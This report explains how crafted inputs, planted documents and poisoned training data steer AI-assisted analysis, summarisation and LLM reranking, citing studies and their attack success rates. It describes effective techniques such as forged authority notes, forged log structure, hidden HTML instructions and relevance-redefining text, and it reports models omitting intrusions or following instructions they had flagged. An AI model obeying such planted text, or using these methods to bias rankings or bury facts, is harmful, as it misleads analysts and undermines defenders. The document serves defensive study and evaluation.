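# Data poisoning and crafted inputs in AI-assisted analysis and labelling

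## What an AI-assisted analysis pipeline does and who can write into it

In AI-assisted analysis, an AI model summarises, ranks or labels material before a person reads it. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Security teams use these models on network logs, and investigators use them on web pages and leaked files. A *pipeline* is the chain from the collected material, through the model, to a human analyst's conclusion.

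Outsiders write much of that material, and some of them want the analyst to reach a particular conclusion. They can write text aimed at the model as well as the analyst, or tamper with the examples a developer uses to train the model. Attacks on training data are older than language models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known one to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. A *steered conclusion* is a wrong conclusion reached because someone deliberately shaped the data or the model behind it. An *ordinary error* is an unintended mistake by the analyst, the model or an honest source.

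Analysts vary in how much they rely on the model's output. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months inside a university's security operations centre, the office that checks alerts for signs of intrusion. The researchers built an assistant that retrieves an alert, queries the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report. During the last four months, analysts reused its output in more than 90% of their closing reports. These analysts were experienced volunteers at a single site, and the assistant presented its evidence so that they could check it easily, so the figure doesn't measure careless trust. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who were more cautious. Most valued models for repetitive work such as writing reports and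 summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. Limiting models to repetitive work is less safe than it sounds, because people rely on the summaries when they make more serious decisions.

### One batch of 10,000 documents

Suppose an analyst has to find out why a warehouse in a port city burned down. The numbers below are invented, and real pipelines merge or reorder some of the steps.

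Collection starts from search terms, a list of sites and a few feeds, and returns 10,000 files: news articles, forum posts, PDFs, scanned notices and chat exports. The analyst never sees what the search terms missed or posts deleted before the collector ran. A claim that 300 sites reprinted arrives as 300 documents. To notice the copying, the analyst needs *provenance*, the record of where an item came from, when, and what was done to it. A collector that stores only a web address and a time preserves little of this record.

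Text extraction converts the files to plain text. Of the 10,000 files, 300 are bad scans that yield nothing usable, which leaves 9,700 text files. Layout, colour and images are lost, and a crossed-out sentence may become an ordinary one. White letters on a white background, which no human reader would notice, can become indistinguishable from the visible text. An analyst who opens the original page may therefore see different content from what the model processed.

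Next, ranking software scores each text against the analyst's question, often by converting both into lists of numbers and measuring how close the lists are. The best 500 go forward. The other 9,200 remain stored, but probably nobody will open them. Many systems rank again for every new question and give the model only the top passages, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This step gives attackers a reason to write text that ranks well, but it can also stop an attack by accident. In the security-log tests of Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a crafted record that retrieval left out had no effect.

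In the labelling step, the model assigns each of the 500 texts one label from a fixed list, say "electrical", "arson", "other cause" or "no cause given". The result is a table that the analyst can count. The labels don't record doubt, so a fire officer's "probably" and an anonymous poster's certainty both become "electrical". Labelling errors matter most when their rate differs between the groups being compared, for instance 2% on local posts and 10% on translated ones. This is called *differential error*, and it can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. One way to check for errors is to add *known-answer items*, whose correct label or summary is already known.

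Eighty of the texts name a cause, and the model summarizes these. If they average 600 words, it reduces 48,000 words to a page of perhaps 400. Even without an attacker, the summary can easily lose disagreements between sources and the exact wording of claims. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced factual errors.

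The analyst reads the page, opens five of the documents it cites, and writes a conclusion. Those five documents can show whether the model misread them, but not what the ranking step discarded, because the pipeline selected them. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that research covered collection and analysis well but underexplored the later stages of verification, reporting and decision support.

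### Instructions and data in one stream

To produce the summary, software joins the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and the 80 documents into one text. The model splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a list of numbers, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It repeats the calculation until the summary is complete.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the user's entry separately, so that the database treats the entry only as data. A language model has no such division. Training can make it more likely to follow the operator's instructions,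 and markers around the documents can signal that they are data, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and warnings as useful practices that do not create a hard security boundary.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the point into a theorem. The word "approve" starts with the same numbers whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Now suppose an ideal guesser has to decide from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted or an untrusted writer, and both are equally likely. Its error rate is

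$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - TV)$$

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 if the two never overlap. Unless they never overlap, some error remains.

The overlap is obvious for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that it also exists deeper in the network, where the numbers also reflect position and context. A small overlap would do little harm, since a total variation distance of 0.98 gives an error of 1%. So the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed. It also doesn't cover designs that enforce the separation, such as a separate program that decides which actions the model may take. Such a program can block a forbidden action, but it helps less with a summary, which has to depend on what the documents contain.

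A model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change while it processes the 80 texts, so a misleading document affects that one output but not the next batch. Training does change the weights, as does fine-tuning, a shorter round of training for a particular job. Every later output then comes from the altered model, whatever documents it receives. Some pipelines also store their summaries for later retrieval or reuse their own labels as training examples, and a misreading in one batch then affects later ones.

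### Three ways in

A *crafted input* is a document, record or field written to change the output of the model that reads it. A crafted input that contains commands to the model, often placed where people won't see them, is a *hidden instruction*, which security writers call indirect prompt injection. Other crafted inputs contain no commands and instead, for example, imitate the pipeline's own formatting.

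A *planted document* is false or slanted material placed where the pipeline will collect it. It may or may not contain instructions to the model. It can deceive a human reader just as well as a model, and propagandists planted documents long before AI models existed.

*Poisoned data* are training or fine-tuning examples that an attacker altered or added to make the resulting model behave as the attacker wants. Often the behaviour appears only when the input contains a particular word, name or pattern, called a *trigger*. One of NIST's examples is a model that summarises incorrectly whenever the input contains a certain phrase, a fault that would not show up in tests without the phrase.

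NIST sorts attackers by what they control. Attackers with *resource control* can change documents or web pages that the model will process in use, and those with *training data control* can insert or modify training examples. *Model control* lets an attacker change the model's weights, and *query access* lets an attacker send the model requests and read its answers. In an analysis pipeline, the analyst has query access, but an outsider with an account for the same commercial model could practise attacks on it.

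| Way in | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted input | Resource control over a single item, or one field of it | Every run in which the model processes the item, until someone removes it |
| Planted document | Resource control, in the form of a place to publish that the pipeline collects from | As long as the document or a copy stays in the collection, and longer in reports that rely on it |
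| Poisoned data | Training data control | As long as anyone uses the model, and possibly in models built from it |

An outsider can gain training data control. Some publishers distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning can also draw on large numbers of human contributors. An attacker with model control can tamper with a model directly and offer it for others to build on. Researchers have found that the implanted behaviour can persist after the new owner fine-tunes the model, and even after further safety training. Deleting the bad examples at that stage does not remove their effect, because it is already in the model's weights.

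In laboratory experiments, attackers have needed to plant only a little material. NIST cites an attack called Phantom, in which one crafted document in a retrieval system's collection was enough to serve several different aims. Such experiments usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model's output changes as the attacker wanted. A rate of zero can mean either that the model resisted the text or that it never received it.

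### Where outsiders write the input

Security logs are an extreme case because an attacker can write into them by sending traffic to a public server, without a password or access to the internal network. When a browser requests a page, for example, the server records the user agent, a short description the browser sends of itself, which can be false. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists other fields that outsiders can fill with whatever they like, including web addresses, domain-name lookups and attempted usernames. A single request can contain both the intrusion and text meant to disguise it. In the paper's experiment with one small model, such text distorted summaries more often than labels. Defenders can't simply stop recording these fields, because they need them as evidence. Other parts of the record, such as the time of arrival and the server's response, are much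 harder to fake from outside because the defender's own machines produce them.

Open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly or commercially available information, gives outsiders even more room to insert material. Dekens (2026), in *When the Source Attacks Back*, describes how the old chain from source to analyst to assessment now has an AI tool between the source and the analyst. A source that once had to persuade a person may now only need to influence the tool that selects or translates material for that person. Dekens treats almost everything in this field as attacker-controlled, including web pages, "leaked" PDFs, chat archives and spreadsheets of names. This is a sensible rule for handling material, but it would be far too strong as a description of who is actually attacking, since most people who post on a forum have never thought about an analyst's model.

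Nobody has good figures for the share who have. Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers had tested the more autonomous systems only under benign conditions. Practitioners are aware of the problem, though. Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list of risks they gave their interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising both.

### Four explanations for one wrong sentence

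Someone set the warehouse fire deliberately, but the analyst's report contains the sentence "The fire started with an electrical fault." At least four different sequences of events could have led to that sentence.

- **Analyst error.** The summary gave two theories, electrical fault and arson. The analyst was in a hurry, copied the first and overlooked the second.
- **Model error.** Eleven articles reported that investigators had ruled out an electrical fault. The model's summary kept the fault and lost the ruling out.
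- **Honest but bad data.** On the night of the fire an officer told a local newspaper that it looked electrical. The paper printed this in good faith and corrected it a week later, after the collector had run.
- **Deliberate steering.** Friends of the arsonist posted the electrical story on thirty sites, worded so that it would rank well. A hidden instruction in one PDF could have had the same result, as could a model fine-tuned on poisoned data with the warehouse's name as the trigger.

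The first three are ordinary errors. The analyst can't distinguish them from the fourth by the wording of the sentence or by rereading the report. The analyst also can't argue that a good model would be unlikely to make such a mistake on its own, because that requires knowing how often it does. Palmieri and colleagues found only one open-source intelligence system with an end-to-end measurement of how often the model made things up. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

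The explanations also overlap. The thirty posts succeed only if the model leaves out the dissenting articles and the analyst doesn't look for them, so a steered conclusion usually involves ordinary errors too. As they delegate more, the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worry more about missing attacks through their own over-reliance than about the false alarms that used to fill their day.

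Intent distinguishes steering from honest error, and the evidence of intent lies upstream, in the original files, their provenance and the history of the model. Some methods leave more evidence than others. An investigator can find a hidden instruction and show it to a colleague. Thirty planted posts, however, may look like thirty people repeating what they read in the newspaper, and then they differ from honest but bad data only in what the writers knew when they wrote them.

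## How crafted text changes a summary

Suppose eleven of the eighty documents about the warehouse fire say that investigators found petrol in three places. A one-page summary can mislead the analyst in several ways. It can leave out the petrol (*omission*) or reduce it to "some unanswered questions about the cause" (*softening*). It can contain a *false verdict* that no document supports, such as "investigators ruled the fire accidental". It can also change the *order of importance*, possibly without any false statement, by putting six sentences on old wiring at the top and half a sentence on the petrol near the end.

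Omission is the hardest of these to notice because it gives the reader nothing to check. An analyst who doubts the verdict can ask which investigator reached it and open the cited document, and a vague phrase can at least prompt a question. When the summary leaves out the petrol, no sentence looks wrong and every citation is accurate. The analyst would have to know about the petrol already, or read the documents that the summary was supposed to replace. Software that compares each statement in a summary with its source also misses the omission, because it checks only what the summary contains. Nor is a gap suspicious in itself, since any one-page summary of eighty documents has to leave out almost everything.

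An attacker can explicitly tell a model to leave information out of its summary. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes a demonstration in which researchers put invisible text into an email. The text told a summarising service to ignore the visible message, summarise the hidden text instead and leave certain things unmentioned. Attackers can also cause omissions indirectly, by making the model treat a matter as already settled.

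### Four kinds of crafted text in security logs

Pandey and Bhujang measured how often this works on security logs. They generated artificial log entries modelled on two public collections of intrusion data. Each test used 200 entries, of which 120 recorded attacks, such as password guessing or attempts to run database commands, and 80 were harmless. In every malicious entry, they added crafted text to one field that outsiders control. gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

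The tests covered four types of crafted text. *Direct commands* told the model to disregard its instructions. *Forged authority* posed as a note from a senior member of the security team who had already cleared the entry. *Forged structure* imitated the marks that end a log record, then added an invented conclusion. *Obfuscated commands* looked like encoded data. Each type was tested on three tasks and at four levels of defence, starting with none, for a total of 48 tests.

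An attack on a label succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on a recommendation succeeded if the model advised doing nothing or argued against escalating. The researchers counted a summary as a success for the attacker if it omitted the attack, followed the planted instruction, or ended by calling the entry harmless when the entry's contents contradicted that.

Without defences, direct commands never made the model label a malicious entry benign, and they corrupted only 7% of summaries. Obfuscated commands failed on every task. Forged authority made the model label 68% of the malicious entries benign, about 82 out of 120. Forged structure did so for only 17% of them but corrupted 96% of the summaries.

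Pandey and Bhujang attribute the weakness of summaries to the number of choices involved. The model has to decide which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express doubt, whereas a label answers a single question, and the traces of the intrusion bear directly on it. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), which studies attacks on models that detect phishing pages, offers an explanation for why forged structure works. A browser applies strict rules to decide where a page or a comment ends, but a model infers the ending from how the text looks, so an imitation can change the model's output without affecting the browser.

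None of the summaries corrupted by forged structure was scored as explicitly labelling the traffic benign. Most left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. A monitoring program that searches summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of them, and it might raise an alarm over an accurate summary that called the traffic "not benign". However, the one corrupted summary that Pandey and Bhujang print describes the traffic as routine and adds that it "has been classified as benign", which seems to conflict with the count of zero. Perhaps the scoring recognised only a formal verdict. Either way, the word search is unreliable, because a summary can omit an intrusion without using any telltale word.

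The 96% also combines several kinds of damage, and Pandey and Bhujang don't report separate rates for summaries that omitted the attack and summaries that softened it. They also don't report a run without crafted text, though the obfuscated commands can roughly stand in for one. The model failed on none of the 120 malicious entries with those commands in place, so the failures under forged structure probably come from the crafted text and not from a general inability to interpret logs.

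### Where the strongest defence did worse

The defences were simple enough for an engineer to add in an afternoon. *Marked fields* put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were data, not instructions. The *keyword filter* kept these tags and replaced suspicious phrases. *Restricted output* used the tags without the filter and limited the answer to a fixed label or a prewritten sentence.

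| Attack and task | No defence | Marked fields | Keyword filter | Restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged authority, labels | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged authority, summaries | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Forged authority, recommendations | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, labels | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summaries | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, recommendations | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
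| Average over all four attack types | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Restricted output is the strongest defence on average because it stops direct commands, which an informed attacker wouldn't bother with. Half of the results in that average come from direct and obfuscated commands, which hardly worked even without a defence. In the six rows for forged authority and forged structure alone, average success falls from about 51% to 33% with marked fields, 23% with the keyword filter and 24% with restricted output.

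In some tests, restricting the output did worse than a weaker defence. Forged authority changed 15% of labels when the fields were only marked and 33% when the output was restricted as well. Forged structure corrupted 27% of summaries with the keyword filter and 38% with restricted output. Each test had 120 malicious entries, so each figure could be off by seven to nine points, which makes the gap in summaries less certain but leaves the gap in labels reliable.

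Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the forged note still reaches the model before it answers, and that having few answers to choose from then shifts more decisions towards "benign". This is plausible for the summaries, where the model had to pick between prewritten sentences. It fits the labels less well, because "suspicious" was an available label and an uncertain model could have chosen it. Whatever the reason, restricting the form of an answer doesn't control how the model arrives at it. The discussion of safeguards covers stronger designs.

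The experiment used one small, now old model and artificial logs that lack the truncation and formatting quirks of real ones. The attackers never saw the model's answers, so they couldn't use them to improve their text. A newer model might resist more of these attacks, but an attacker who could adapt would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest.

Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst calibrated to earlier research, and it predicted that direct commands would get 92% of undefended malicious entries labelled benign. The real model labelled none of them benign, which is a good reason to distrust old figures. Their own 96% could go out of date in the same way.

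### Instructions in the invisible parts of web pages

Web pages give an attacker more places to hide text than a log field does. Verma and Yadav (2025), in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, made 141 pairs of pages, including news articles, product listings and privacy policies. Each pair had one clean page and one with an instruction in its HTML code, where a visitor wouldn't see it. Two open models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B, received both the code and the visible text and wrote a one-paragraph summary.

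The researchers then judged by hand whether the instruction had influenced each summary. In their results, which cover 140 of the injected pages, the instruction worked on 41 pages for Llama (29%) and 22 for Gemma (16%). They tried eight hiding places, but all the successes came from four: the page's description tag, comments in the code, fully transparent text and a hidden script. Each page used one randomly chosen hiding place, so these counts don't show which place works best.

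Verma and Yadav also measured how far the summaries of each pair diverged. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the average overlap was 0.30 for Llama and 0.33 for Gemma. Similarity of meaning averaged about 0.70 for both. A model can also write two different summaries of the same clean page, and the researchers didn't measure how much such summaries differ. Llama followed nearly twice as many hidden instructions as Gemma, yet their similarity scores are almost the same. This suggests that the scores mostly reflect ordinary variation and that the hand count of followed instructions is better evidence.

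The count is still weak evidence that hidden text can steer an analyst. In the paper's printed example, the hidden instruction was to write the summary in the voice of a pirate, and the model did so, which any reader would notice. The example shows that invisible text can change a model's output, but an attacker who wants to bury a fact needs a change that looks normal.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran a larger test with 100 of the instructions they had found on real websites. They had 13 models summarise the pages, each in four formats, for 5,200 runs. The models followed the instructions far less often than in Verma and Yadav's test. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed them in 5 of 800 runs (0.6%), and the models with at most 8 billion parameters followed them in 4.2% of runs.

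Page format made a large difference to compliance. When the researchers stripped a page to plain text, compliance averaged 3.9% across all models and reached 8% for the small ones. With the HTML left in, it was 1.1%. Models can sometimes tell from the HTML that a passage sits in a comment or an invisible box, which they can't do from extracted text. However, fuller formats had lower compliance partly because long pages exceeded some models' input limits and produced no usable summary.

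The closed models flagged the attack in a quarter of their runs. But in six cases across the experiment, a model flagged the planted instruction and still followed it, for example by switching to German.

### Newer models and better disguises

Of the real instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 99% were direct attempts to override the model's task. The low success rates of these instructions therefore agree with Pandey and Bhujang's results for direct commands, but they are weak evidence about an attacker who forges a note from a senior colleague.

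In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested crafted text in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In one task, models summarised an email thread, and the attack succeeded if the summary contained a link chosen by the attacker. Forged authority placed the link in 69% of summaries by GPT-4o and 68% by GPT-4.1, while direct commands did so in 0% to 2%. On GPT-5.6, a 2026 model, forged authority succeeded in an average of 61% of cases across email summaries, peer reviews, job applications and code reviews. Without any attack, the model produced the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time.

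Forged authority still works on at least one recent model. In the peer-review version, however, the forged note was several times longer than the other texts and combined invented awards, threats and answers to likely objections. Some of its advantage over the other attacks may therefore come from its length and detail.

Forged structure worked less well in these tests. The closest example was a short line claiming that the model's task was already complete, which got the link into only 2% of GPT-4o's email summaries and none of GPT-4.1's. The line didn't imitate the format of the email thread, so this result doesn't refute the 96% rate, but it gives no reason to expect such a high rate elsewhere.

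Omission is a greater worry than an inserted link, because readers can see the link. Two of Liu and colleagues' other measures come closer to capturing omission. Using a small open model, they counted peer reviews that listed no weaknesses and code reviews that contained no comments. Without an attack, these made up 0% of the peer reviews and 1% of the code reviews. Forged authority raised the shares to 99% and 100%, and a plain command raised them to 90% and 97%. At least with a small model, then, crafted text can readily suppress criticism that the model would otherwise have written.

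Two other 2026 studies also used logs. In one of them, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 83.4% against three production models. That average covers four aims, of which concealing the attacker's activity was one; the others were raising false alarms, stealing data and taking over the output. When they split crafted text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time would receive only fragments, the attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time.

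In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud logs and tools for repairing faults. GPT-4o resisted one blatant planted command in all five trials, but in all five it ran another that cited an invented company procedure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command as written. When Shah told the models only to investigate and report, most of them stopped running planted commands almost entirely. This does not show that their reports were unaffected, because Shah counted commands and did not assess whether planted explanations appeared in the reports.

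Recent models differ widely in how well they resist prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a general benchmark in which an attacker had up to fifteen attempts. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, whereas Liu and colleagues report 61% for GPT-5.6. The two tests used different tasks and attacks, and a success rate from one pipeline is a poor guide to the rate in another.

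### How much else the model receives

Pandey and Bhujang's model processed its log entries one at a time, which probably helped the attacker. Emerging Evaluations Project varied the number of records surrounding the crafted text when five small open models summarised security logs. The attack counted as successful if the summary included an instruction for the analyst to contact an address belonging to the attacker. It succeeded in 60.4% of runs when one of ten records was crafted, but never when one of fifty was, even though the retrieval step delivered the crafted record every time. Putting several crafted records in a batch of ten lowered the success rate to 13.6%, possibly because the models treated repeated text as noise.

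Padding the input does not reliably protect against crafted text. Liu and colleagues' attacks worked inside very long documents, and in email summaries they worked slightly better when placed in the middle or at the end (about 70%) than at the beginning (62%). Analysts also narrow the input themselves. Someone investigating a suspicious login will ask for the few records around it, and a record crafted to look relevant is likely to be among them.

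The fifty-record result applies to attackers who want inserted text to appear in the summary. An attacker who wants the summary to omit a single intrusion may not need crafted text, because a summary of a large batch may well leave it out anyway.

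## How crafted text moves documents up or out of a ranking

A document can also be dropped before the model writes any summary. In the warehouse example, the ranking step sends only 500 texts forward, and someone who wants to steer the conclusion can try to get a favourable document into that set or keep an unfavourable one out.

Ranking often takes two rounds. A fast program called a retriever compares every text with the analyst's question, using shared words or lists of numbers that represent the texts, and picks candidates. A slower but more accurate program, the reranker, then puts the candidates in order. Engineers increasingly use language models as rerankers.

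### Four ways to rank with a language model

- *Scoring one document.* The model receives the question and a single text and returns a grade, say from 0 to 3. Software then sorts the texts by grade.
- *Comparing two.* The model decides which of two texts is more relevant. Comparing every pair among 500 texts would take 124,750 decisions, so this method is expensive.
- *Ordering a list.* The model receives several texts and writes out their labels from most to least relevant.
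- *Picking the best of a set.* The model names the most relevant of, for example, four texts. A sorting program repeats this with different sets until it has the top of the ranking.

When a model scores one document at a time, a text can affect only its own grade, but it can still earn a grade it doesn't deserve. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) made 53 passages of random words and inserted a search query into each. With basic instructions, GPT-4 graded about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". Inserting a sentence that claimed the passage contained the exact answer worked less well, and all but one of the larger models gave such passages a 0. GPT-4 had otherwise agreed with human judges about as well as they agree with each other, so a check of average agreement would have missed the weakness. The models tested dated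 from 2023 and 2024, and the newest, GPT-4o, was mostly unaffected.

The other three methods put several candidates into the same input as the question and the instructions. Words in one candidate can then change how the model treats the other candidates or how it interprets the comparison.

### Replacing the task and redefining relevance

In *The Ranking Blind Spot*, Qian, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two attacks on these shared inputs. The first replaces the task by giving the model a different, easier job whose answer is always the attacker's document. The second redefines relevance, so that the model still compares the texts but applies a standard that the attacker's document automatically meets. The second attack is more practical because, unlike the first, it doesn't require the attacker to know roughly what form of answer the ranking software expects.

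The passages came from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which human judges grade how relevant each passage is to a query. The researchers first had a model rank a few unaltered passages. They then added crafted text to a passage that the model had not put first and had the model rank them again. The attack succeeded if the model now put that passage first. On GPT-4.1-mini, text that redefined relevance succeeded more than 99% of the time with all three comparison methods.

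Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, repeated the experiment with 4,096 ranking tasks for each combination of model, ranking method, attack and dataset. They added more models and four specialised collections, covering biomedical research, arguments, fact checking and encyclopedia entries. Each list or set contained four texts.

The table gives some of their success rates on TREC's 2019 web passages, with the crafted text at the end of the passage. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

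| Model | New task, comparing two | New task, best of set | Redefined relevance, comparing two | Redefined relevance, best of set | Redefined relevance, ordering a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 73.0% | 3.3% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 87.2% | 8.0% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.2% | 56.0% | 38.2% | 39.0% | 29.8% |
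| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 94.9% | 71.0% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL (3B) | 4.4% | 6.3% | 3.0% | 5.3% | no valid lists |

The table omits task replacement in ordered lists because Yin and colleagues found an error in the original attack text for that condition and dropped it from most of their analysis. Ordering a list was generally the hardest method to attack, but the difference mattered mainly for smaller models. With Llama-3.3-70B, redefining relevance nearly always worked, whichever method the software used.

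### Model size, document length and position

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, even though they are better at judging relevance. A plausible reason is that an attack made of instructions only works on a model that can follow them. One exception was the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which chose the attacker's passage in 75% of pairs when the text redefined relevance, compared with 3% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version. Attacks on Gemma-3-1B had low success rates, but it was hardly a safer choice, because it ranked documents worse than simple word matching even without an attack.

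A small test by Qian and colleagues also conflicts with the main result. They took the top ten Google results for each of ten queries and added crafted text to the page that the model had ranked last. The page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B but only 0.8 to 2.3 places with Llama-3-70B, depending on the wording of the ranking instructions. Ten queries are too few to overturn the main result, but they suggest that a page is less certain to reach the top when the model ranks whole web pages.

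Document length may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues found the highest success rates on encyclopedia entries averaging 50 words and lower rates on argumentative texts averaging 292 words. Crafted text makes up a smaller share of a long document, so it probably has less influence on the model. Neither study tested models from 2026, and the results given earlier for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 show how much newer models can differ.

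Qian and colleagues concluded that the position of crafted text in a document hardly matters. The larger study confirmed this for most comparisons of two texts, but one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95% to 58% when the text redefining relevance moved from the end of the passage to the beginning. When the models picked the best of a set, crafted text at the end often did better by 10 to 20 points.

### Why Flan-T5 resisted

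Flan-T5, an older Google model family, has an *encoder-decoder* design. The encoder represents each word in the input using the words both before and after it, and the decoder then generates the answer. Most current language models have only a decoder, which represents each word using only the words before it.

The two Flan-T5 models chose the attacker's text in about 3% of cases on average. They also ranked documents well, so their resistance wasn't just a result of poor ranking ability. Yin and colleagues suggest that processing text in both directions gives less weight to whatever comes last. They add that Flan-T5's training, which included filling in missing text, may have taught it to detect passages that don't fit.

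The study didn't test either explanation. Flan-T5 was the only encoder-decoder family included, so its resistance could come from its training rather than its design. It also never produced a valid ordered list, with or without an attack, which limits its use as a replacement.

### What a successful attack does to a ranking

Attack success rates don't show how much worse the whole ranking becomes. To measure that, researchers often use *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG. Each document contributes its relevance grade, divided by a number that grows further down the ranking:

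$$DCG@k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad nDCG@k = \frac{DCG@k}{\text{DCG@k of the ideal order}}$$

Here *rel_i* is the grade of the document in place *i*, and *k* is the number of places that count. The divisor is 1 for first place, about 1.58 for second and 2 for third.

If three documents have relevance grades of 3, 2 and 0, the ideal order gives a sum of 3 + 2/1.58 + 0, or about 4.26, and an nDCG of 1. If crafted text pushes the irrelevant document to the top, the order becomes 0, 3, 2. The sum falls to 0 + 3/1.58 + 2/2, or about 2.89, and the nDCG falls to 2.89/4.26, or about 0.68. Some researchers give high grades extra weight, which would change the result slightly.

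Yin and colleagues used this measure on a fuller pipeline. A word-matching retriever found candidates, and a language model reranked the top 100 by repeatedly picking the best of four. The researchers added crafted text to every candidate that human judges had graded irrelevant. Averaged over fifteen models, nDCG for the top ten places fell from 0.66 to 0.29. The word-matching order alone scored 0.51, so reranking under attack was typically worse than not reranking. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.73 to 0.07 in its worst condition, while Flan-T5-XL stayed at about 0.69.

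This is close to a worst case. The attacker would need to know which candidates were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them, including pages from unrelated publishers. Yin and colleagues call these conditions unlikely in practice. *SCI-Defense* (2026), which studies manipulated product rankings, more realistically assumes that the attacker controls only one candidate, their own listing.

Even a completely successful attack does limited damage to nDCG if it alters only one document. If ten equally relevant documents fill the top ten places and an irrelevant one jumps to first, nDCG is still about 0.78. An attack can also succeed by moving one irrelevant document above another, which leaves nDCG unchanged. Attacks succeeded more often on the encyclopedia entries than on the web passages, but reduced the quality of their rankings less.

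For an analyst, however, one promoted document can matter more than the average quality of the list. If that document contains a false account of the fire, the summary may open with it even when the nine documents below are good. An attacker may also need to promote only one document when a model ranks job applications or research papers. Both come up later among the hidden instructions found in real documents.

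### Planted documents have to be found and believed

A planted document can steer an answer only if the retriever selects it for the analyst's question and the model then bases its answer on it. If the system gives the model only the top five documents, a false document ranked 400th has no effect, however convincing it is.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker could meet both conditions with very little material. The researchers added five texts for each target question to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. The summary of the USENIX conference version gives 90%, also with five texts per question. A huge collection offers little protection here because the planted texts compete only with the few documents relevant to the question.

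Collection size may still matter in some systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which attacks became less successful as the collection grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. A larger collection can contain more genuine documents on the same question, which would make it harder for crafted text to outrank them. Neither result reliably predicts the attack success rate in another pipeline.

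*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many altered documents get past the retriever, using Amazon product descriptions and Qwen3-8B. The pipeline retrieved ten products, reranked them and passed the top five to the model, which recommended three. The researchers altered products that would normally have ranked tenth.

When the researchers placed such a product directly among the ten candidates, text that redefined relevance got it recommended in 41% to 46% of cases. When the product first had to be retrieved, the rate fell to between 12% and 17.5%. The crafted text made the description a poorer match for the shopper's query, and the word-matching retriever selected only about half of the altered products.

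Across all seven attacks, about a fifth of the altered products failed at retrieval, though some attacks lost far fewer. Text that another language model had refined by trial and error still succeeded in about 40% to 59% of cases. Many published success rates leave out the retrieval step, so they overstate the threat from crude attacks more than from careful ones. The experiment tested only one small model and one kind of search, and results may differ for an analyst's collection.

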